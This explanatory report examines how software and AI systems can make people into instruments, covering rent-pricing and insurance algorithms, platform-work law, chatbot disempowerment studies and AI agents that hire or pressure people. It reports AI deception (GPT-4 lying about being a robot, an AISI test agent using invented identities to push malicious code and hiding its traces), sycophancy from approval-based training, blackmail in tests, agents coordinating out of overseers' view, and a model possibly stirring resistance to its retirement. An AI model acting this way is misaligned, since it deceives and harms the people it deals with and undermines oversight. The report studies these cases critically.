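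The principal was the company's management, since the software did not set the target or discipline anyone. Without the target, staff could have weighed the same forecast against other information. It is less clear who the principal was at Humana, a competitor that also used nH Predict and faces a similar lawsuit, because Humana was relying on a forecast from a company that its largest rival owned.

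### Landlords who let software set the rent

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Its models estimate, among other things, how likely prospective tenants are to apply for an apartment and current tenants are to renew. The software is controversial because, according to the Justice Department, it relied on nonpublic information that competing landlords shared with RealPage.

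Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats and can charge $1,000 or $1,100 a month.

| Rents | Flats let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,000 | 95 each | $95,000 each |
| One charges $1,000, the other $1,100 | 100 and 80 | $100,000 and $88,000 |
| Both charge $1,100 | 90 each | $99,000 each |

Both landlords do better if both charge more. But once they do, either can gain another $1,000 by undercutting the other. Landlords who want high rents therefore need some assurance that their competitors will not lower theirs. A common adviser that has everyone's data and discourages discounts could provide that assurance.

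The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that it did much of this. According to the complaint, the software had features to limit rent decreases, and RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations through an "auto accept" function and pricing advisers who monitored compliance. Landlords could decline a recommendation, but RealPage made this difficult and time-consuming, according to the summary of the complaint in American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). RealPage called the allegations "baseless" and said its products were legally compliant, as reported in Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*.

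The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, which a judge approved the following May, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage has to:

- stop using competitors' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent,
- train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old,
- stop modelling local effects in areas smaller than a state,
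- remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices,
- stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and
- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

Auto-accept must also stay off unless a landlord turns it on, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. Landlords can still use the software, and competitors that all follow one model may end up with similar rents even if the data are a year old.

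WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina is continuing its own case. In October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved a separate settlement in which 41 property companies will pay renters about $360 million. The companies also deny breaking the law, and the renters' case against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. Because RealPage and the property companies settled these claims, no court has decided whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

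Landlords fit the idea of an unwitting instrument least. At least one understood the product well. The Justice Department quotes a landlord who liked it because it used other subscribers' data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing". Landlords could refuse a recommendation with some trouble, and those who profited from higher rents would presumably agree to the arrangement again. The employees who quote the rents to tenants have less say and may not know where the numbers come from.

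The American Antitrust Institute reads the complaint as describing RealPage as an "algorithmic cartel manager". On that reading, the landlords are joint principals who delegated to RealPage and its software a task they could not legally do in a meeting. RealPage also had its own interest, since its product was worth more to each landlord if the others followed it. The tenants paid for this arrangement but were not party to it.

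### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely control. The operator shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

This could happen to the naviHealth employee. If a company says software only guides its staff, formally a person made each decision, and a family whose father went home too early may blame her. But if she had kept him in care, she would have missed her target. Uber drivers face a milder version when passengers complain to them about fares they did not set and cannot see.

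So far, though, the lawsuits have targeted companies rather than their employees. The Lokken family sued UnitedHealth, and the renters sued RealPage and the property companies. Courts can hold the owner of a system liable when the stakes justify a long case and somebody obtains the internal documents. Everyday blame, such as an angry phone call or a bad rating, leaves no court record and probably falls on the employee who deals with the person affected.

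### Europe's rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, including cleaners, carers and translators as well as drivers and couriers. The law presumes that they are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that those facts include automated monitoring and decisions, so a contract that calls someone self-employed matters little if an app manages her.

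Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says the Directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. Workers can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, track workers off duty, or predict whether they will join a union.

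These rules mostly help workers find out what a system is doing and object to particular decisions. They do less for a driver who understands the terms and has no better way to earn a living. The presumption of employment may matter more to him, because employees are entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay. Human Rights Watch wants national laws to guarantee pay for waiting time as well, since workers in its research spent 30 to 50 per cent of their hours waiting unpaid.

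The effectiveness of human review also depends on the reviewer's incentives. If a manager had to confirm 99 per cent of the software's decisions to meet her own target, her review would formally comply with the rule but give the worker very little protection.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By late November, only three of the 27, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked it to. Poland's draft goes beyond the minimum and would let labour inspectors themselves start the process of reclassifying workers, as Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) explains. The Directive will not help the drivers whose records Binns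 and colleagues analysed, because Britain has left the EU.

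## Conversation records: users who defer to chatbots

Drivers and insurance staff follow software because their pay or their jobs depend on it. People can ignore a chatbot's advice without penalty, but some let it decide what to text an ex-partner or whether a colleague is plotting against them. The companies that run chatbots hold records of these conversations, which involve real decisions and far more people than any experiment.

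### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could weaken people's control over their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

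Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by persuading her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her to put economic needs above nature when those are not her priorities. It could distort her action if she were short of time and submitted a public comment it had drafted that misstated her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS are just as able to live by their values.

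A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. Most doctors don't abuse this power, but they could, because they control the prescriptions and explain the illness.

The researchers started with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those where the issue hardly arises, such as requests for help with code, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and confirming someone's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Software grouped summaries of the conversations by theme, so the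 researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the research:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are low rates, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Such potential was also more common among people who were in distress or emotionally attached to the chatbot.

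The severe rates are the least certain. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe cases. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. That agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe when severe cases are so rare. If it wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases in that row would be mistakes. The method also misses cases. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

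### Users who ask to be told

In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented anything. When the risk was to users' value judgements, it typically judged people it knew only from the user's description, calling a partner toxic or manipulative. When the risk was to users' actions, it most often wrote complete scripts. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction.

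Anthropic concludes that these users are "not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts and rarely push back. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the records partly support it. A man who sends a message that Claude scripted is pursuing his own aim, perhaps badly, and his act serves no objective of Claude's. Most of these users are therefore not instruments in the sense used here.

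A user who asks a chatbot "am I wrong?" presumably wants to know whether she is, and she has not agreed to a biased answer by asking. If training has made the chatbot inclined to agree with people, the answer she gets depends partly on a bias she doesn't know about and so can't correct for.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, and no signs of distorted value judgements. Some users who had adopted conspiracy theories went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators, and most still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

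These figures probably miss many cases, because each conversation was analysed separately. A woman who leaves her husband on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later may never tell Claude. The records also can't show whether a chatbot caused what a user did. Someone who is convinced that his neighbours are stalking him might have confronted them anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare users like him with similar people who had no chatbot or a less agreeable one.

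Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, list the company as their employer. Its models did the rating, and outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations. However, the company published unflattering results, and the team released its prompts so that other developers can run the same analysis on their own records.

### What users reward

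Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked this way, from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, as expected, since regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. It was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

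People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The ratings matter because developers train chatbots on people's preferences, often through a preference model, software that predicts which reply people would favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that took over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each with Claude, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies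 picked at random. This preference model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour, whereas users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have encouraged it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after giving more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

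OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's own early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

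Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results were good, none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the update.

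By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised a problem with the model's behaviour. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many of them within a few days. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when trials with users went well. It also admitted that advice on deeply personal matters had not been a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it.

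This is the closest real counterpart to the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings. It is good evidence that training partly on approval can push a popular product towards telling people what they want to hear, even when no one at the company wants that. But it doesn't show a chatbot singling out susceptible users, which was the more worrying result in the simulations. OpenAI's account also includes no figures on how many people took the bad advice.

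### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can influence people until they actively oppose its retirement. If that happened here, the protesters did not know that GPT-4o had influenced them to defend it.

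In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend, and about 13 per cent said the user's work depended on it. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Many objected to having no choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

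*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied a longer period, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the relationship they had built with it, doubts about whether the replacements were good enough, and objections to how OpenAI had handled the change. Some of OpenAI's conduct seems to have added to the anger. The company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at GPT-5's launch, and a member of its technical staff later posted, "I hope it dies soon".

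These reasons are enough to explain the campaign. People grow attached to products, build their work around them and resent losing them without being consulted. When the companion app Replika scaled back romantic conversations in 2023, many of its users were distraught. People have also organised hashtag campaigns against changes to Twitter and Reddit, although neither product could have talked them into it.

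Neither Lai nor Wu examined GPT-4o's messages to users, so their data cannot show that the model asked for help. Better evidence would be conversations in which it raised its retirement unprompted and urged people to oppose the decision, if this happened more often than with other models in similar circumstances. Even then, the model might only be repeating what users had told it about the campaign.

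If a company trains a model to be liked, its users will be more reluctant to lose it, and their protests may keep it running even if the model plans nothing and has no information about its retirement. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about six more months after OpenAI first removed it, though some of that time may have been to let people move their work elsewhere.

### Spirals on Reddit

Adele Lopez (2025) makes a stronger claim in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To learn what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic, she looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be sentient. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes these characters, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, as obsessed with a quasi-religious ideology about recursion and "The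 Spiral". Some of the texts worked as prompts that might produce a similar character when pasted into a chatbot, so each user who shared one could help the character spread. Lopez thinks most cases were parasitic, but only exceptional ones involved psychosis.

The posts' themes are similar enough to need explaining. But Lopez went looking for such accounts, so her collection doesn't show how common they are among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Public posts also leave out most of the conversation behind them, so a reader usually can't tell whether the chatbot first suggested spreading the text or the user asked it to play a prophet.

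There are several simpler explanations for what these people did:

- **Role play.** Some users may have been writing fiction with a chatbot and enjoying it.
- **Community.** People who post about spirals find others who reply, and learn what the group likes, much as other users learn to post more outrage.
- **Altruism.** Someone who sincerely believes that a chatbot is sentient may think that she is helping a being in trouble.

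Many of these people were using the same few models and copying one another's prompts, which would tend to produce texts with similar themes even without a common purpose.

The word "parasitic" suggests something that gains from its host. A chain letter has no aims, but it spreads because people copy it, and versions that promise good luck spread further than versions that promise nothing. Prompts could spread in the same way, because people keep sharing the ones that produce the most striking characters. Users would then be helping the texts to spread, even if no model had that aim. *Persona Parasitology* notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what predictions follow from the idea.

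Researchers could give new copies of several models ordinary prompts that don't mention spirals or sentience, and count how often the models ask users to publish something. If the models rarely did so, most of the effect would come from the users and the prompts they share. If one model often did, researchers could look for the cause in its training. Lopez's cases are a good reason to run this test, but they are not evidence that a model sought to spread itself.

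### When the law counts influence as manipulation

The most direct legal limit on manipulation by AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examine the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the final Act of 2024 kept its main conditions. The ban applies only if a case meets all three:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
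- **Effect.** The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
- **Harm.** This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is likely to.

A distorting effect is enough, even if the company did not intend it. But "purposefully" seems to require that somebody or something meant to use a manipulative technique. In the GPT-4o episode it is hard to say who did, because OpenAI wanted a more helpful model and its users wanted pleasant replies.

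Franklin and colleagues would look for purpose in the system's behaviour, using the same minimal notion of intent as Carroll and colleagues. They cite a test under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. GPT-4o could have written more candid replies, and training rewarded it for winning approval. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the model predicted that flattery would win approval or had only picked up a habit that training rewarded. A regulator might do better to ask what the company knew. If a company sees in its own records that a model is distorting people's decisions and leaves the model unchanged, it becomes much harder to call the effect unintended.

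The other conditions are also hard to prove from conversation records. A user's regret suggests that she would have decided differently without the chatbot, but many users never express regret, and those who adopt false beliefs tend to be satisfied. Franklin and colleagues also object that the Act protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now, and the harmful decision might follow much later, when it would be hard to trace to the system.

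Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban does not mention purposeful techniques, so it may fit these cases better. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, but these were mostly signs of problems such as isolation, relationship crises and depression, which may not all qualify under the ban. It is also debatable whether a chatbot that agrees with everyone is exploiting the people most harmed by agreement.

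China's rules for AI services that interact with people in a human-like way took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable the custom human-like agents on their platforms, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

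## Case reports: AI agents that hire, ask or pressure people

People usually start conversations with chatbots, but an AI agent with an email account and a payment card can contact people first, including those who never chose to deal with it. In the documented cases, AI agents have hired strangers for small jobs, attacked a man's reputation and posed as several people at once.

What we can learn about AI agents from these cases depends on how much the agents decided for themselves. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against placing systems on a single scale of autonomy, because a weak model can hold broad credentials while a strong one has no authority to act. It is more useful to ask who or what decided to involve a person, chose which person, and settled what to tell them. In the earliest case, people made most of those choices.

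### The TaskRabbit worker

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and had falsely told him that it was not a robot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had been testing whether the model could copy itself onto new servers and keep running. A system that tried this would often run into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

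ARC Evals' log of the test, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the idea of hiring someone came from the testers. They told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs. Its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The testers gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

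The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker from the site's list and sent him the details. He opened the account within minutes. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent him a screenshot of the puzzle, and he replied with the answer.

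When a second puzzle appeared, the worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model went back to enter his answer.

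Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recall that the press first presented this case as a model spontaneously hiring a human. They conclude that the testers engineered most of it but that the model itself chose to lie about its eyesight. That seems right, although the testers had already given the model a false name to use. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was too unreliable to replicate by itself.

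The worker knew what the job was and what it paid, but not that his client was software or that he was taking part in a safety test. His question suggests that he was at least curious. The case is now mostly of historical interest, because current models can operate a browser without a researcher's help. It still shows how a model can turn to deception partway through an ordinary task because an honest answer might have ended it.

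### A marketplace where software is the client

The man on TaskRabbit had good reason to assume his client was a person, but on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, the intended clients are AI agents. They can post tasks, choose among applicants and pay through the site. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February.

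The site gave each client an identifier based on how they connected. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99 (32.7 per cent) came through programmatic channels, which let software post directly. Of those 99, 47 used a protocol that connects AI agents to outside tools, and 52 used keys that the site issues to programs. The median price across the site was $25 per worker.

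Each listing also had a label for the type of client. The label was "human" on 300 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels, so workers could not rely on it to identify the type of client.

Workers usually could not find out why a task was wanted. Several listings asked them to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. The request would look the same to a worker whether it came from someone updating a directory or someone planning a burglary.

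A person can produce a programmatic listing by writing a short script or by telling an AI agent exactly what to post, so such a listing doesn't show that an AI agent decided to hire someone. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation and found an account that had posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". That is too fast for someone typing each listing by hand, but a simple script could post at that speed without deciding whom to hire. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot rule out a human operator behind even the most suggestive accounts.

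Some listings told workers to send results to an address that, on any computer, refers to that same computer. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as another sign, a trace of software waiting for answers on the client's machine. But a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the results to his own computer, so the address may show only that whoever or whatever wrote the instruction had not checked that it would work for anyone else.

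The clearest abuse came from people. One client used the web page to offer $60 an hour to a software engineer who would attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's professional profile. Other clients wanted workers to open email accounts in bulk. Mehta and Deshkumar consider three kinds of adversary. They say they directly observed malicious people using the site's tools, found only suggestive evidence of AI agents exceeding what their owners wanted, and did not observe AI agents hijacked by outsiders.

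Some of the most quoted listings may have been stunts. In one, an AI agent called Clawdia asked for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as a complete path from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the same listing but describes the site's users as coders and grifters, some of whom want to make money and others to post something funny, and notes that some users call the site a scam. Another listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." Either an AI agent acting unprompted or an owner who wanted attention could have written that, and the listings alone don't show how many were staged.

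Whoever the clients were, they do not seem to have treated workers well. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client neither accepted the application nor paid. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients routinely collect the work at the application stage and then disappear. One trial is weak evidence of a routine practice, and clients may also have closed listings because they had lost interest. The data also cover only roughly the site's first two weeks, when many people were probably trying it out.

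### Threats in a test and in public

People can turn down a $25 errand without losing anything else. In two other cases, an AI agent threatened to make a refusal costly.

The first case comes from tests Anthropic staged in 2025, in which AI models had a chance to blackmail someone. Krook cites one where an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. This is evidence that a model can use a private fact to threaten someone without being told to. It is poor evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere, because the researchers designed the situation to find out whether the model would do it. Dharna and colleagues leave most such tests out of their collection because they wanted behaviour that had surprised researchers who were studying something else.

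In the second case, in February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to an open-source software project. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer who decides which proposed changes go into the software, rejected it. According to Krook, the agent responded by writing and publishing what Shambaugh called "a personalized hit piece" about him. Shambaugh believed the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

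In this case the target was real and the situation was not a test. Unlike a staged test, a published attack comes without a record of everything the model received. The agent's owner might have asked for the article, encouraged a combative style or known nothing about it. A reader of the article could not tell which, and so could not tell how far the decision to attack was the owner's or the agent's.

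Both threats could work even if the target knew their purpose. Shambaugh knew which code the attack was about. If it had worked, he would have approved the code to protect his reputation, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation.

### False identities in a government test

The best-documented case of an AI agent choosing to deceive real people comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing seven models on a security challenge that each had to solve on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of the 122 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

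AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, accounted for 17. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent incidents.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting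 harm.

An agent in the test also left public messages offering to collaborate with other AI agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

AISI had made the conditions permissive on purpose, to find out the most that the models could do:

- The agents had open access to the internet, which AISI intended for downloading tools.
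- AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for other purposes or not to deceive people.
- No monitoring system watched the runs closely enough to stop an agent midway.

In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to do this, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions.

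The public does not get these models in this configuration, so the rate of ten runs in 122 applies to one demanding test and is weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI adds that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it was willing to deceive him within what it treated as a game. That is still dangerous when the maintainer is real, but it would need a different remedy than if the agent knew it was deceiving a real person.

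Even with these reservations, the agent itself made choices that people had made in the TaskRabbit test. Its testers had given it a goal, but it decided to involve people, found its targets and invented false names. If the maintainer had been deceived, he would have become an instrument in the full sense, because his approval would have served a purpose that the agent was hiding from him.

The maintainer was also hard to persuade. In the experiments where language models outperformed professional canvassers, the models were talking to paid volunteers who had agreed to listen, whereas a maintainer expects strangers to propose bad code and loses little by saying no. AISI nevertheless warns that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

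AISI was investigating its own test, and it has an interest in showing that its work matters and in limiting criticism of its precautions. But it admitted several failures, including relying on an old judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It also plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What AI agents write about people

An agent that treats a human reviewer as an obstacle may be repeating a common pattern in how AI agents write about people. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines such writing in about 1.1 million posts and as many comments by 103,408 agents on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents.

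The researchers searched the posts for sweeping statements about humans, such as claims that they always or never do something. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the actual generalisations and label the quality on which each one judged humans. This identified 5,248 evaluative sentences.

| Quality judged | Share of evaluative sentences | Negative judgements, as a share of all evaluative sentences |
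|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 53.4% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% |

About 73 per cent of the judgements were negative, and most of those were about competence. The agents wrote that humans are slow, forget things and fail to notice problems. Xu and colleagues worry that such talk could make human oversight look like a weak check that agents can reasonably work around.

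The table overstates how much the agents complained. The search found candidate sentences in only about 1.4 per cent of posts. GPT-5.1 also identified 5,695 generalisations that described humans without judging them on any of the four qualities, and 85 per cent of these were neutral. Some complaints are also fair, since a person checking a program's work is slower than the program.

A small group of posts is more directly relevant to whether people can become instruments. These posts discuss ways for agents to manage the humans they work for, such as staging bugs, sending false progress signals or delaying replies, so that the person feels dependent or overestimates the agent's effort. Xu and colleagues found them by searching for posts that mentioned hostility to humans and then reading the results, so the collection shows that such posts exist but not how common they are. A post that recommends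 staging a bug is also not evidence that any agent has done so.

Hostile language shows some sign of spreading between agents. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" for humans and received comments. On 11 of these posts, a commenter used a similar label, and five of those commenters had not done so before. These numbers are too small to establish much, and an agent that repeats a word from the post it is answering may only be matching the conversation's style.

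It is also unclear whose views the posts express. An owner can give an agent a persona, and a persona that insults humans probably gets more attention than a polite one. To find out whether the words matter, researchers would need to compare what agents post about people with how the same agents treat their owners.

### When the person who did it did not know

Suppose a courier delivers a package for an AI agent, not knowing that its contents will injure the recipient. Criminal law has long used the term "innocent agent" for someone who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. Here "agent" means the person who is used, not the software. Krook, who considers the question mainly under English law, gives the example of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, although she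 had given the child the apple.

The doctrine treats the person who knew as the one who committed the crime and protects anyone who genuinely did not know. A worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty through wilful ignorance. The engineer who reads in the listing that the job requires discretion, and accepts $60 an hour to sit interviews in another person's name, would have trouble claiming that he suspected nothing.

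An AI agent could make real ignorance more common by dividing a crime into harmless parts. In one of Krook's examples, a user who wants to rob a bank has an AI agent hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach the user to pick locks. None of them needs to know about the others. In this case, a court can still hold the user responsible because he intended the robbery.

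The doctrine of innocent agency, which moves responsibility from the person who acted to the person who directed the act, works less well when no human intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent, "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user did not want this, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers thought they were helping an ordinary business. The software made the plan, but it is not a legal person and cannot legally have a guilty mind, so there is no one to whom the doctrine can move responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

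The table gives Krook's view of who would be criminally liable in three of his five scenarios.

| Situation | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent goes beyond a lawful request | No | No | Only with knowledge of the crime |
| The user orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Only with knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Only with knowledge of the crime |

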